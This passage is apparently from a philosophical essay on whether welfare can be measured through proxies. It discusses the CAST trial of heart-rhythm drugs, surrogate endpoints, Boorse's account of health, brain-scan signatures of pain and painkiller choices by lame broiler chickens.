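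Temperature also has precise connections with pressure, volume, melting and the work that engines do. Physicists could therefore measure it in several ways, and a mistake in one method could show up as a disagreement with another. No known law connects welfare to anything else so exactly. Even in physics, the separate methods were sometimes weak. When the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank, his critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. Chang judged that each of their standards was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with each other.

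Perhaps the biggest difference is that people lost nothing they cared about when they trusted the thermoscope over their skin about the warmth of caves, because they wanted to know how warm the air was, not how it felt. If researchers trusted a measure of welfare over a woman's feeling that her life was miserable, a hedonist would object that the feeling was part of what the researchers had set out to measure. Tal doubts that this kind of iteration will work for quality-of-life questionnaires, partly because ethical considerations bear on whether they measure the right thing. Physicists could treat greater consistency as an improvement without asking what it left out, but a welfare questionnaire might well become more consistent if its designers removed the questions about grief.

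## Heart-rhythm drugs: health markers as a stand-in for welfare

Doctors can count heartbeats and measure tumours far more consistently than anyone can measure welfare. A learner could therefore use a health marker as its effect variable and class whatever worsens the marker as harmful. In the 1980s, many American doctors relied on one such marker, the number of irregular heartbeats, when treating heart attack survivors. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed that two drugs that reduced these irregular heartbeats were killing patients.

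### Why doctors treated the extra beats

A ventricular premature beat is an extra heartbeat that starts in one of the heart's main pumping chambers before the next regular beat is due. Many people who have them feel nothing. But DeMets and Friedman report in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that heart attack survivors with frequent premature beats died at about four times the rate of other survivors. Many of these patients died suddenly, when the heart's rhythm broke down.

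The drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppressed the extra beats very well. According to the cardiologist Mike Lauer in NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), doctors reasoned that because premature beats meant a higher risk of sudden death, drugs that removed them should prevent sudden death. Earlier trials of such drugs had not shown that they saved lives, but many doctors thought the drugs so obviously worked that it would be unethical to test them against a placebo. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) cites manufacturers' estimates that more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide by 1989.

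### How the trial worked

CAST enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms. The drugs could hardly make these patients feel better, so almost the only reason to treat them was to help them live longer.

Each patient first tried one or more of the drugs. Only those whose premature beats fell by at least 80 per cent entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them either the drug that had worked for them or a matching placebo. A drug had therefore improved the marker in every patient in the main trial. If suppressing the beats saved lives, it should have done so in these patients.

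The investigators planned to enrol 4,400 people, to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 30 per cent fall in sudden deaths. They chose a statistical test that could detect only a benefit, and accepted a one-in-twenty chance of finding one by luck. Before enrolment began, an independent safety board lowered this to one in forty. It also added a matching boundary for harm, the point at which there would be enough excess deaths on the drugs for the board to consider stopping the trial. The board didn't expect to need this boundary, but it meant that the trial could show harm as clearly as benefit.

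The board first saw results in September 1988, with the groups labelled only "Drug X" and "Drug Y". One group had 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients, and the other had 19 among 571. The board thought these numbers too small to act on and did not ask which group was which. When the gap widened over the winter, the board had the labels revealed and checked, and asked the clinics to look for unreported deaths. In April 1989 it recommended stopping encainide and flecainide.

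The table gives the final figures, which DeMets and Friedman take from the trial's 1991 report. Patients had been in the trial for ten months on average.

| | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Death or cardiac arrest from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Death or cardiac arrest from other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Death from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |
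| Patients in the total whom doctors revived | 7 | 1 |

The totals are 8.3 per cent of patients on the drugs and 3.5 per cent of those on placebo. Excluding patients whom doctors revived, there were 56 deaths on the drugs and 25 on placebo. Some accounts instead give 56 of 730 and 22 of 725, the figures in the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989).

Fainting, angina, heart failure and other non-fatal problems were about equally common in the two groups. Investigators who recorded only the premature beats and these problems would have concluded that the drugs worked and did no harm.

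Few patients had taken moricizine, and their results slightly favoured it, so the trial continued with that drug alone. Previously, everyone had taken a drug during the trial's opening phase, so nobody could tell whether the drugs had caused any of the deaths that occurred then. The investigators now gave half the patients a placebo for the first two weeks. In those two weeks, 17 patients died suddenly on moricizine and 3 on placebo, and the board stopped the trial in 1991.

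Philosophers disagree about what went wrong. As *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts, Howick uses the case to argue that statistical evidence is better than reasoning about how the body works. Holman replies that the case shows massive bias from industry sponsorship and is therefore a poor test of either kind of evidence. Maloney observes that advertisements in medical journals played down the drugs' tendency to cause dangerous rhythms, which gives Holman some support. But even unbiased figures on how well the drugs suppressed premature beats would not have revealed the deaths.

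### What a marker has to do

Medical researchers call a marker that replaces the outcome they really care about a surrogate endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict condition for using one. A test of whether a treatment changes the marker must also be a valid test of whether it changes the true outcome. In practice, he required the marker to carry some information about the outcome and to satisfy the following equation, given here in simplified notation:

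p(outcome | marker, treatment) = p(outcome | marker).

The condition is that once we know how a patient's marker has behaved, also knowing which treatment she received does not help us predict her outcome. For CAST, this would mean patients with equally frequent premature beats were equally likely to die whether they took a drug or a placebo. If that had been true, and if fewer beats went with fewer deaths, the drugs would have lowered the death rate. They raised it, so the condition must have failed.

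Prentice uses breast cancer screening to show how demanding the condition is. Deaths from breast cancer take years to accumulate, so researchers might count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead. To satisfy the equation, "advanced" must be broad enough that women without the diagnosis have almost no risk of dying of breast cancer. It must also be narrow enough that screened and unscreened women with the diagnosis are equally likely to die. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

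A marker may also satisfy the condition for only some treatments. Prentice thought blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in a comparison of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a comparison of cholesterol drugs, which could prevent heart disease without changing blood pressure. Similarly, smoking habits might stand in for lung cancer when researchers compare anti-smoking lessons, but not when they compare drugs meant to prevent the cancer. This is a serious limitation for a learner, because it would mostly use the marker to classify treatments that nobody has tested yet.

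### The surrogate paradox

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves a marker, and patients with a better marker tend to have better outcomes, yet the treatment makes outcomes worse. The table uses made-up figures for 100 patients who take a drug and 100 who don't to show how this can happen.

| | Patients | Deaths | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug, premature beats rare | 20 | 1 | 5% |
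| No drug, premature beats frequent | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| Drug, premature beats rare | 80 | 12 | 15% |
| Drug, premature beats frequent | 20 | 4 | 20% |

Patients whose premature beats are rare have a risk of death 5 percentage points lower than other patients, with or without the drug. The drug makes premature beats rare in 80 of 100 patients instead of 20, but it also adds 10 percentage points to everyone's risk, so 16 patients die with it and 9 without it. If the drug had added only 2 points, 8 patients would have died, one fewer than without it, though its effect on the marker would have been the same.

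VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, proved that the paradox can occur only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The treatment also affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the marker, and in the opposite direction.
- Something else influences both the marker and the outcome, so their correlation misrepresents what changing the marker would do.
- The people whose marker the treatment improves are not the same people whose outcomes depend on the marker.

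The made-up drug meets the bypass condition. A common influence is also plausible in real patients, since damaged heart muscle could cause both premature beats and sudden death. But if premature beats were only a sign of damage, suppressing them would have had no effect on deaths. The extra deaths must have come from suppressing the beats or from something else the drugs did. Maloney notes that such drugs can turn harmless extra beats into a lethal rhythm, which fits the excess of deaths from arrhythmia, though the trial did not establish the cause. The mismatch between people could also have contributed, if the drugs mainly removed beats that would never have killed anyone.

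Relying on a marker can also mean missing a benefit. Beta blockers, another type of heart drug, improved survival in similar patients, and Maloney reports that this apparently had nothing to do with suppressing premature beats. A learner that judged drugs by how well they suppressed premature beats would have undervalued beta blockers.

Statisticians have since looked for ways to estimate the danger. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, use an earlier study that measured both the marker and the true outcome to assess a new study that measured only the marker. They estimate how plausible the paradox is in the new study if conditions differ between the two by a specified amount. Other researchers have worked out how many individuals could be harmed despite a favourable marker, according to the survey of this work in *A Distributionally Robust Framework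 for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026). These methods can show that a marker is too fragile to rely on. But Hsiao and colleagues' method still requires a study that measured the outcome itself, and a researcher has to judge how different the new conditions might be.

### How often regulators check markers now

Doctors have good reason to trust some markers. Lauer points out that many drugs that lower blood pressure or cholesterol also prevent strokes, heart attacks or early deaths. But regulators often accept markers on much weaker evidence.

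The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives "breakthrough therapy" status to drugs for serious conditions when early evidence suggests they are substantially better than existing treatments. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2024), in *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies*, examined all 157 original uses that the FDA approved with this status up to the end of 2023. In 113 of them, or 72 per cent, the main trials used only markers as primary outcomes. Of these, 52 were accelerated approvals, which require only that the marker be reasonably likely to predict a benefit. For all 52, the FDA required the companies to confirm the benefit in a later study. The other 61 were traditional approvals, for which the marker is supposed to be known to predict a benefit, and the FDA required a confirming study for only 4.

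For 10 of the 61, the FDA's table of acceptable surrogates didn't list the marker for any disease. Not all 10 were speculative, though. One was whether a malaria drug cleared the parasite from patients' blood, which is much closer to the illness than premature beats are to sudden death.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises on which treatments the health service in England and Wales should pay for. Wheaton and Bujkiewicz (2025), in *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment*, reviewed 47 of its appraisals of cancer drugs from 2022 and 2023. Eighteen of the appraisals used a total of 37 surrogates. Randomised trials supported 11 of these surrogates, observational studies supported 7, clinical opinion alone supported 12, and 7 had no supporting evidence. The appraisals stated how strongly the surrogate was associated with the final outcome in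 only 6 cases, though some cited papers that gave a figure. They estimated how much a drug's effect on the surrogate would change the final outcome in only 2 cases. One of these estimates was that a drug that delayed the worsening of cancer by five months would extend life by about 8.7 months. NICE recommended 17 of the 18 drugs, 2 of them only through a special fund for cancer drugs.

Two of the appraisals used the time patients stayed on treatment as a surrogate for the time before their cancer worsened or they died, which is itself a common surrogate for survival. Something similar can happen in the United States. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* (Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad, 2024) reports that the FDA sometimes approves a drug because it shrinks tumours and then accepts a delay in the cancer's progress as confirmation. This is a practical version of the regress,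 in which one proxy is used to support another and nobody may ever compare either with how long patients live.

When researchers do make that comparison, the markers often fail to predict a gain. Elbaz and colleagues found 147 cancer drug approvals from 2006 to 2023 that were based on a surrogate and for which the drug's effect on survival was later tested. Patients lived longer in 38 cases, and no gain was demonstrated in the other 109. This is much less alarming than CAST, because failing to show that a drug prolongs life is not evidence that it shortens life. A trial can miss a real gain if it has too few patients or if those in the comparison group switch to the new drug. Some of the drugs may also have improved patients' lives without prolonging them, although Elbaz and colleagues say that earlier research found few such drugs.

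### Why death was enough in CAST

CAST showed that the doctors were wrong without relying on a theory of welfare. The safety board only had to compare survival, which is also enough to tell that cyanide is harmful and carrots are not. Deciding whether a death was due to arrhythmia took some medical judgement, but the difference was also clear in deaths from all causes. This supports the reply that an imperfect proxy is good enough to start with, as long as there is a better standard to check it against.

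The comparison was enough partly because the patients had so few symptoms. The FDA had also approved the two drugs for patients whose irregular beats were less dangerous but did cause symptoms, if a doctor thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Suppose one of these patients has palpitations so severe that she can't sleep or work. A drug would stop them but add one percentage point to her chance of dying this year. She could learn the size of that risk from a perfect count of deaths, but not whether it was worth taking.

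For such cases, medicine has a broader standard than death. Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, describe clinically meaningful endpoints as direct measures of how patients "feel, function, and survive", and the FDA uses nearly the same words. Researchers check markers against these three outcomes, but they don't normally check the outcomes against anything further.

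It stops at a judgement about welfare, because whoever drew up the list had to decide which facts about patients matter for their own sake. The judgement is easy to accept, since hedonists care about how people feel and most objective lists would include being able to do things. But the list leaves out whether patients get what they want from life, except where this affects how they feel or function. It also provides no way to weigh its items against each other, so it can't settle whether the woman with palpitations should take the drug. And researchers usually use questionnaires to find out how patients feel, and these need checking too.

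### Whether biology can end the chain

Someone might hope to end the chain at a biological fact instead. The philosopher Christopher Boorse's *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977) gives the best-known account of health that seems to allow this. On this account, health is the absence of disease, and a disease is roughly an internal state that reduces some bodily function below the level typical of the species. A body part's function is what it contributes to survival and reproduction. The typical level is set by a reference class, such as people of the same sex and similar age. To find out whether a 60-year-old woman's heart is healthy, a doctor would check whether it works as well as is typical for women of about that age. Boorse argues that none of this requires a value judgement, because biologists can discover what hearts do and how well they usually do it.

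This account deals well with CAST. The drugs gave patients a more typical number of premature beats, but Boorse judges a heart by how well it contributes to survival, and more of the treated patients' hearts failed. A designer who followed Boorse would have evaluated the drugs by the deaths rather than by the number of premature beats.

Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, argues that Boorse can't show that health depends on empirical facts alone, because someone has to choose the reference classes. If lifelong smokers had their own class, a smoker's damaged lungs could be typical and therefore healthy. Boorse can answer that he meant natural classes whose members share the same biological design, and smokers' lungs are built like anyone else's. That rules out a class for smokers, but it is less clear why it should allow separate classes for different ages. Hearing gets worse with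 age in nearly everyone, and on Boorse's account an 80-year-old with typical hearing for her age is healthy. Someone could equally compare her with adults in general and conclude that she has lost a function. As with the choice of an effect variable, further measurements would not settle which comparison to use.

Even if Boorse is right that health involves no values, a learner would still need to know whether losing normal function is the same as being harmed. In several ordinary cases it is not:

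- A man who has a vasectomy because he wants no more children loses a normal function, but he may well be better off.
- The pain of labour accompanies a body doing what bodies normally do in childbirth, and most women would still be glad to have less of it.
- The 80-year-old would probably gain from a hearing aid, although by the standard of her age nothing is wrong with her ears.

A learner that used normal function as its effect variable would class the vasectomy as a harm and would see no reason to relieve the other two. People can recognise these as mistakes only because they already have some idea of what is good for the man and the two women. Boorse can accept this, because his theory is about health, not welfare. In a 2024 reply to the philosopher Jerome Wakefield, Boorse quotes his own earlier remark that no human being is completely free of pathology at every level of the body's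 workings. If every pathology were a harm, everyone would be suffering harms, many of which they would never notice.

Wakefield defines a disorder as a dysfunction that also harms the person by the standards of her culture. Two fused toes that cause no trouble are therefore not a disorder, even if something went wrong as they formed. This fits the way people usually talk about disorders, but it means a designer can't teach a learner about harm simply by giving it a medical list of disorders, because whoever wrote the list had to judge which dysfunctions were harmful. Boorse's definition avoids this circularity by leaving harm out, but the designer would still have to say which departures from normal function are bad for people.

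## Pain: self-reports, brain scans and behaviour

A woman with a kidney stone doesn't need a medical list of disorders to know that something is bad for her. If she says sincerely that she is in agony, it would be odd to ask for her evidence. Pain is therefore the strongest candidate for ending the chain of standards. A learner that used pain reports as its effect variable might not need another standard to check them against, and few people would ask for a justification for treating agony as bad.

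This combines two independent claims, one about evidence (a sincere report settles whether someone is in pain) and one about value (pain is bad for the person who feels it).

### Why self-report is the standard

Most doctors and researchers use a definition of pain from the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP). The 2020 version defines pain as an "unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that is associated with damage to the body or resembles one that is. This wording includes pain for which doctors can find no damage. The IASP distinguishes pain from nociception, the nervous system's response to a harmful stimulus, because nerves can respond without the person feeling pain.

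If pain is an experience, only the person who has it can observe it directly, which is why self-report became the standard. According to the notes to the IASP's 1979 definition, if people regard an experience as pain and report it as they would report pain from an injury, others should accept that it is pain. According to the slightly weaker 2020 notes, others should respect the report.

The 1979 definition also included experiences "described in terms of" damage to the body. Critics complained that this left out newborns, animals and anyone else who can't describe what they feel. Raja, Carr and colleagues (2020) recount in *The Revised IASP definition of pain* that the task force that rewrote the definition consulted the philosopher Peter Singer. He and two colleagues replied that the old wording confused what pain is with how to tell whether someone is in pain. On their view, a report is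 evidence of pain but isn't part of what pain is, so it could be wrong.

### A pattern in the brain

Some patients can't report their pain, and insurers and courts sometimes doubt those who do, so researchers have looked for a measure that doesn't depend on reports. The best known comes from *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain* (Wager, Atlas and colleagues, 2013), which describes four studies with 114 healthy volunteers. The studies used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen levels.

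In the first study, 20 people lay in a scanner while a device heated their left forearms. The researchers chose four temperatures for each person, one that felt warm but not painful and three that were increasingly painful. The volunteers rated what they felt, and a machine-learning program searched for the pattern of brain activity that best predicted the ratings. The pattern is a list of weights, one for each small cube of brain tissue. Multiplying the activity in each cube by its weight and adding the results gives a number that should be higher when the person is in more pain. The program's predictions for people it had not trained on were off by about one point on a nine-point scale.

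The table shows how well the pattern distinguished painful heat from other experiences. In the first two columns of results, the researchers counted a scan as pain if its number was above a threshold. In the last column, they compared two scans of the same person and counted the one with the higher number as more painful.

| Comparison | Pain correctly identified | Absence of pain correctly identified | Correct choice between two scans |
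|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: painful heat or warmth | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Study 2: painful heat or warmth | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Study 3: painful heat or warmth | 85% | 78% | 93% |
| Study 3: painful heat or photograph of ex-partner | 85% | 73% | 95% |
| Study 4: painful heat or warmth, before painkiller | 90% | 81% | 90% |
| Study 4: painful heat or warmth, on painkiller | 86% | 62% | 76% |

The second study used 33 new volunteers and a different scanner. After the researchers controlled for temperature, the pattern still predicted how much the heat hurt, so it reflected more than how hot the device was.

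For the third study, Wager and colleagues recruited 40 people who had recently been through a romantic break-up and still felt intensely rejected. In the scanner they looked at photographs of the ex-partner and of a close friend. This was a hard test, because rejection activates many of the same brain regions as a burn. The pattern responded much more strongly to heat than to photographs of the ex-partner, and its response didn't distinguish the ex-partner from the friend. But it would have classified 27 per cent of the volunteers as being in physical pain while they looked at the ex-partner.

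In the fourth study, 21 volunteers received remifentanil, a powerful opioid painkiller. At the highest concentration, the pattern's response was 53 per cent lower. It fell by the same amount when the researchers had told the volunteers they were getting no drug.

Later work found that the pattern is less specific to pain than these results suggest. *Investigating the specificity of the neurologic pain signature against breathlessness* reports that the pattern also responded when people were short of breath, and even more strongly when they did a finger exercise. The researchers took this as a fault in the pattern rather than as evidence that the exercise is painful, because people know that it doesn't hurt.

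### Differences between people

Suppose Ann rates three levels of heat as 2, 4 and 6, and Ben rates them as 5, 7 and 9. If the pattern gives readings of 1, 2 and 3 for both, the readings match the rise in each person's ratings perfectly but don't show that Ben reports more pain than Ann.

Han, Ashar and colleagues (2022), in *Effect sizes and test-retest reliability of the fMRI-based neurologic pain signature*, combined eight studies with 295 participants in total. Within each person, higher readings of the signature went with higher pain ratings, and the effect was very large. Between people, the correlation was only 0.20, so the signature accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in how much pain different people reported. Han and colleagues concluded that the signature cannot stand in for differences between people's reports.

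Reports were also more consistent than scans. On a measure of reliability where 1 is perfect, ratings from the two halves of a session scored 0.92 and the pattern scored 0.84. The pattern needed at least 60 trials per person to reach excellent reliability, whereas ratings needed only one. The exception was a group of patients with chronic back pain who had two sessions a month apart, with five trials in each. Their ratings scored 0.26 and the pattern scored 0.46.

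Hoeppli, Nahman-Averbuch and colleagues (2022), in *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity*, applied heat of 48°C to 101 people, whose average pain ratings ranged from 0.07 to 10 on a ten-point scale. All 101 showed the pattern of brain activity, but its strength had no detectable relation to how much pain they reported. The method could detect differences between people for sound, since those who rated a noise as louder showed more activity in brain areas that process sound.

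Ann and Ben may feel the same pain, with Ann simply more stoical. Hoeppli and colleagues argue that most of the differences in ratings reflect real differences in pain. People who gave high and low ratings did not differ in anxiety, depression or other traits likely to bias their ratings, and those who gave low ratings needed a larger rise in temperature before they reported a change. This is reasonable evidence, but the temperature result is weaker than it looks, because someone who only ever used the bottom of the scale might also report smaller changes.

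Other brain measures may do better. Zhang, Geng and Hu (2025), in *Neural variability reliably encodes interindividual differences in the perception of pain intensity*, analysed datasets of scalp-electrode recordings from 633 people and found that variability in brain activity was correlated with how well a person could tell pains of different intensity apart. People do differ in this ability, but it isn't the same as how much they hurt.

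### Two patients with fibromyalgia

Unlike pain from heat that an experimenter applies to a healthy arm, chronic pain comes and goes without an obvious cause. Lee, Jo and colleagues, in *Personalized brain decoding of spontaneous pain in individuals with chronic pain* (2026), studied it in women with fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain. They trained a separate model for each of two patients, using 23 scanning sessions for one and 28 for the other. The correlation between predicted and reported pain was between 0.40 and 0.65, depending on the patient and the averaging period. When they used each woman's model to predict the other's pain, the correlations were close to zero or negative, and none was statistically significant.

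An earlier pattern, meant to work for everyone, also failed with both women. Researchers had trained it on volunteers with hot sauce on their tongues, and IASP reports that it could distinguish patients with chronic back pain from healthy people with 71 to 73 per cent accuracy.

Lee and colleagues warn that their models may not be detecting pain itself. The study had no comparison condition, so a model could have used anything that reliably accompanied a patient's pain, such as memory or the effort of paying attention to it.

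The models had to be trained on the patients' own pain ratings. Each woman used a trackball to rate her pain continuously for half an hour per session, for a total of 11.5 hours for one and 14 for the other. Once trained, the models could predict differences between sessions from scans during which the patient rated nothing. Only in that sense do they predict pain without relying on a patient's verbal report, as Neuroscience News described them in *AI Decodes the “Brain Fingerprint” of Chronic Pain*. Recording from electrodes inside the brain doesn't remove the need for ratings. *Decoding Chronic Pain States from Distributed Intracranial Recordings* (Saal, Khambhati and colleagues, 2026) also used the patients' own ratings, and could tell high from low pain better than chance in five of six patients.

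### Checking scans against the reports they were meant to replace

All of these researchers trained or tested their measures on self-reports. Michael Robinson, a psychologist at the University of Florida, objects to this circularity in the IASP blog post *Brain Image Biomarkers for Pain*. He argues that people propose brain scans because they think self-report is unreliable, then validate the scans by how well they match self-report. In his comparison, a computer using ratings of pain or mood could distinguish patients with chronic pain from other people with 90 to 100 per cent accuracy, but its accuracy was only in the 70s when it used brain scans. The ratings had an advantage, however, because the patients had fibromyalgia, which doctors diagnose largely from what patients tell them.

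Training on reports also copies any error that all the reports share, and comparing the predictions with the reports would not reveal it. Even so, the research is more informative than Roxanne's test of her fuel gauge, because the pattern could have failed on new people, responded as strongly to a photograph as to a burn, or stayed the same when volunteers received the opioid remifentanil. But each of these results would count as a failure only because of what people say about their experiences. If the pattern had not changed when volunteers received remifentanil, researchers would have blamed the pattern rather than the drug, since patients have long reported that opioids relieve pain.

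### Whether a scan could overrule a report

Suppose a model that predicts pain from brain scans has closely matched the ratings of one of the women with fibromyalgia for months. One morning she rates her pain as 2, but the model predicts 8 from her scan. If she turns out to have been holding the trackball the wrong way round, the researchers would be right to trust the prediction over her rating. In the same way, people trusted the thermoscope in caves after it had roughly agreed with their sense of warmth elsewhere. But the researchers would have reason to trust the prediction only because of her other reports, including her admission of the mistake.

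Sincere reports can also be wrong even when the person records them correctly. A patient who dreads the dentist may cry out when the drill touches a tooth with no living nerve. Once the dentist explains this, she may agree that she felt only vibration and fright, so a later report again corrects an earlier one. The stopping point is therefore better described as what a person would say after paying attention and clearing up misunderstandings than as what she says first.

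It is harder to justify believing a scan over a careful report that the person stands by. Such disagreements do occur with placebos. Han and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which placebo treatments moderately lowered people's pain reports but left the brain pattern almost unchanged. *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation* reports a similar result for volunteers who tried to make their pain better or worse by thinking about it differently. The pattern followed the temperature of the stimulus but showed no effect of their efforts.

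These people may have felt less pain through changes in parts of the brain that the pattern doesn't cover. This is at least as likely as their having changed only what they said. Researchers have mostly taken the possibility seriously enough to look for what the pattern missed, revising the brain measure when it disagreed with reports. *Quantifying cerebral contributions to pain beyond nociception* presents a second pattern, also trained on ratings. Together, the two patterns explained about a quarter of the variation in single ratings, and 89 per cent after the researchers averaged over groups of 25 trials with similar ratings.

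To trust the scan over the person's report in such a disagreement, we would need grounds for thinking that it tracks the experience better than the person's own judgement does. Consistency helped Regnault choose between thermometers, but here it mostly favours the reports. An insurer would have even weaker grounds for using a scan to reject a claim, because the brain pattern is almost no guide to which of two people is in more pain. Wager and colleagues warned that their method could not rule out pain in someone whose brain produces it in an unusual way.

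Brain scans may be most useful for people who can't report pain, but nobody can check their scans against self-reports. *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures* applied the adult patterns to scans of 37 newborn babies. Ten adults had first confirmed that the strongest pinprick was mildly painful. Using the adult patterns this way assumes that they mean the same thing in a brain a few days old.

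### Lame chickens and painkillers

Behaviour is another kind of evidence that doesn't depend on words. Many broilers, chickens raised for meat, have trouble walking. *Self-selection of analgesic drugs by broiler chickens* (Danbury, Chambers and colleagues, 1997) cites a survey of intensively reared birds in which 90 per cent had a detectable abnormality and 26 per cent had one severe enough to affect their welfare. There was little direct evidence that lameness hurt, although people assumed it did.

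Danbury (2000), in *Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens*, let lame and sound birds from commercial flocks choose between two feeds of different colours, one of which contained the anti-inflammatory painkiller carprofen. The birds first learned to tell the feeds apart and could then eat as much of either as they liked. In an initial experiment with different concentrations, lame birds walked better the more of the drug they took. In the main experiment, which used one concentration, lame birds ate significantly more of the drugged feed than sound birds did, and the lamer a bird was, the larger the share of drugged feed in its diet.

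*Effect of carprofen on lameness in broiler chickens* provides separate evidence for the same conclusion. Sound birds crossed an obstacle course in about 11 seconds with or without carprofen. Lame birds took about 34 seconds without the drug and about 18 with it, so it removed about 70 per cent of the difference between lame and sound birds.

The two results support each other less than they seem to, because both depend on carprofen, which reduces inflammation as well as pain. A bird with less swelling might walk faster, and learn to prefer the feed that made walking easier, even if its legs had never hurt. Danbury and colleagues mention that chickens under heat stress prefer food of a colour they have learned to associate with vitamin C, which suggests that chickens can learn to prefer a food for benefits other than pain relief.

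Hothersall, Caplen and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of carprofen, meloxicam and butorphanol on broiler chickens' performance*, tried to separate the two effects by including an opioid, which relieves pain without reducing inflammation. They put birds in four centimetres of tepid water, which chickens mildly dislike sitting in, and timed how long they stayed standing. Lame birds stood longer on carprofen or on meloxicam, a similar drug. The opioid did not change standing time and seemed to make birds drowsy in another test, so the experiment did not separate the two effects. Based on their results and other studies, Hothersall and colleagues still think the anti-inflammatory drugs probably relieved some pain. They also note that a 2011 study failed to replicate the finding that lame birds choose more of the drugged feed.

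A negative result is also hard to interpret. *Self-administration of an analgesic does not alleviate pain in beak trimmed chickens* (2008) found no evidence that young hens with trimmed beaks ate more carprofen than hens with whole ones. It concluded that carprofen doesn't relieve pain from cut nerves, but the hens would have behaved the same way if a light trim had left them in no pain.

The evidence from chickens is therefore not the kind of independent check Isaac had in mind when he discussed methods that converge on Avogadro's number. It also depends on human self-reports, because we know that drugs like carprofen relieve pain largely from what patients have said. But it has one advantage over a brain scan. A bird that felt something in its leg but didn't mind it would have no reason to seek relief, so a preference for the drug would be evidence that the feeling was bad for the bird.

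### Feeling pain without minding it

People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition caused by brain damage, say that a pinprick hurts but aren't distressed by it. Some smile or laugh, and they may not pull their hand away. If their reports are accurate, they are in pain, but the pain doesn't seem to be bad for them, at least while it lasts.

Pain asymbolia is a problem for the IASP's 1979 notes, which tell doctors to accept a person's report of pain but not to call an experience pain if it isn't unpleasant. A patient with asymbolia reports pain that isn't unpleasant, so doctors can't follow both instructions. They could decide that the patient is using the word wrongly, but then even a sincere report would have to be checked against some other standard. Or they could accept the report and give up the idea that pain is always unpleasant, but then a report of pain would no longer be enough to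 show that anything bad was happening.

Intensity and unpleasantness can also diverge in people without brain damage. In one of the breathlessness experiments above, remifentanil lowered the average unpleasantness rating from 61 to 49, but the intensity rating only from 71 to 68. A designer who wants to measure harm should therefore ask people how unpleasant an experience is. Wager and colleagues trained their pattern on intensity, so even a perfect version of it might give the same reading for an asymbolic patient as for someone in distress.

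Many people also accept pain willingly. All the volunteers in these studies agreed to have their arms burned or their tongues covered in hot sauce. Their pain could still have been bad for them, since people can accept a harm for the sake of a larger benefit. One test is whether the person would remove the pain if everything else stayed the same. Someone having a vaccination would almost certainly say yes, so the pain is bad for her even though the protection outweighs it. Someone who loves very hot curry would say no, because the burn is part of the meal he wants. Both might rate their pain as equally intense, but only the person being vaccinated has a reason to want less of it.

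### Whether the badness of pain ends the regress

Hedonists and many other philosophers think that the badness of pain needs no further justification. If someone asks why agony is bad for the person feeling it, the best answer may be that anyone who has felt it already knows. On this view, the regress in step 4 of the circularity objection stops at an experience whose badness people can check for themselves.

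Because of asymbolia, the claim has to be about unpleasant pain, or suffering. Pain may be unpleasant because of a quality of the feeling itself, or because the person wants the feeling to stop. The second account easily explains the asymbolic patients, who don't want their pain to stop. But then the chain ends at a desire, and Parfit's example of the addictive drug gives a reason to doubt that every desire is a guide to what is good for someone. Defenders can answer that wanting a present feeling to stop is a special case, because the person knows exactly what the desire is about.

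If someone can't bear an experience, it is hard to say what more it would take for it to be bad for her. This weakens a sceptic's possible argument that evolution would have made people hate pain whether or not it was bad, because animals that ignored injuries tended to die. Arguments of this kind are still a good reason for caution about many other human convictions.

People can therefore defend starting from the claim that suffering is bad. This doesn't refute step 5 of the objection, because someone would still have to tell the learner which end of the pain scale was worse. Like the comparison between living and dying, this is a small piece of information, and the main theories of welfare agree on it in ordinary cases.

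With that information, a learner could discover which injuries, illnesses and treatments cause suffering, and which of two drugs relieves it better for a given patient. Comparisons between patients would be less reliable, because neither reports nor scans show whether pain that Ben rates 7 is worse than pain that Ann rates 4.

A learner that counted only pain would also miss any harm that doesn't hurt. The heart patients in CAST had few symptoms, and the drugs that killed some of them caused hardly any. A few people are born unable to feel pain, and they often injure themselves badly without noticing. The learner would class their condition as a benefit. It would miss some suffering too. In Wager and colleagues' third study, people reported feeling about as bad when they looked at a photo of their ex-partner as when the heat hurt them, and the brain pattern counted as a success because it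 did not respond to the heartbreak.

A pain scale also would not measure the value of relief. A woman dying of cancer may refuse a dose of morphine that would end her pain, because it would make her too drowsy to talk to her children. Her pain ratings would be higher than if she had taken it, but refusing may still have been best for her.

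## Choices: inferring what is good for people from what they pick

The dying woman's refusal of morphine suggests that talking to her children was worth more to her than relief, and this could not be learned from her pain ratings. If people generally pick what is better for them, a learner could find out what is good for people by recording what they pick, without first being given a theory of welfare.

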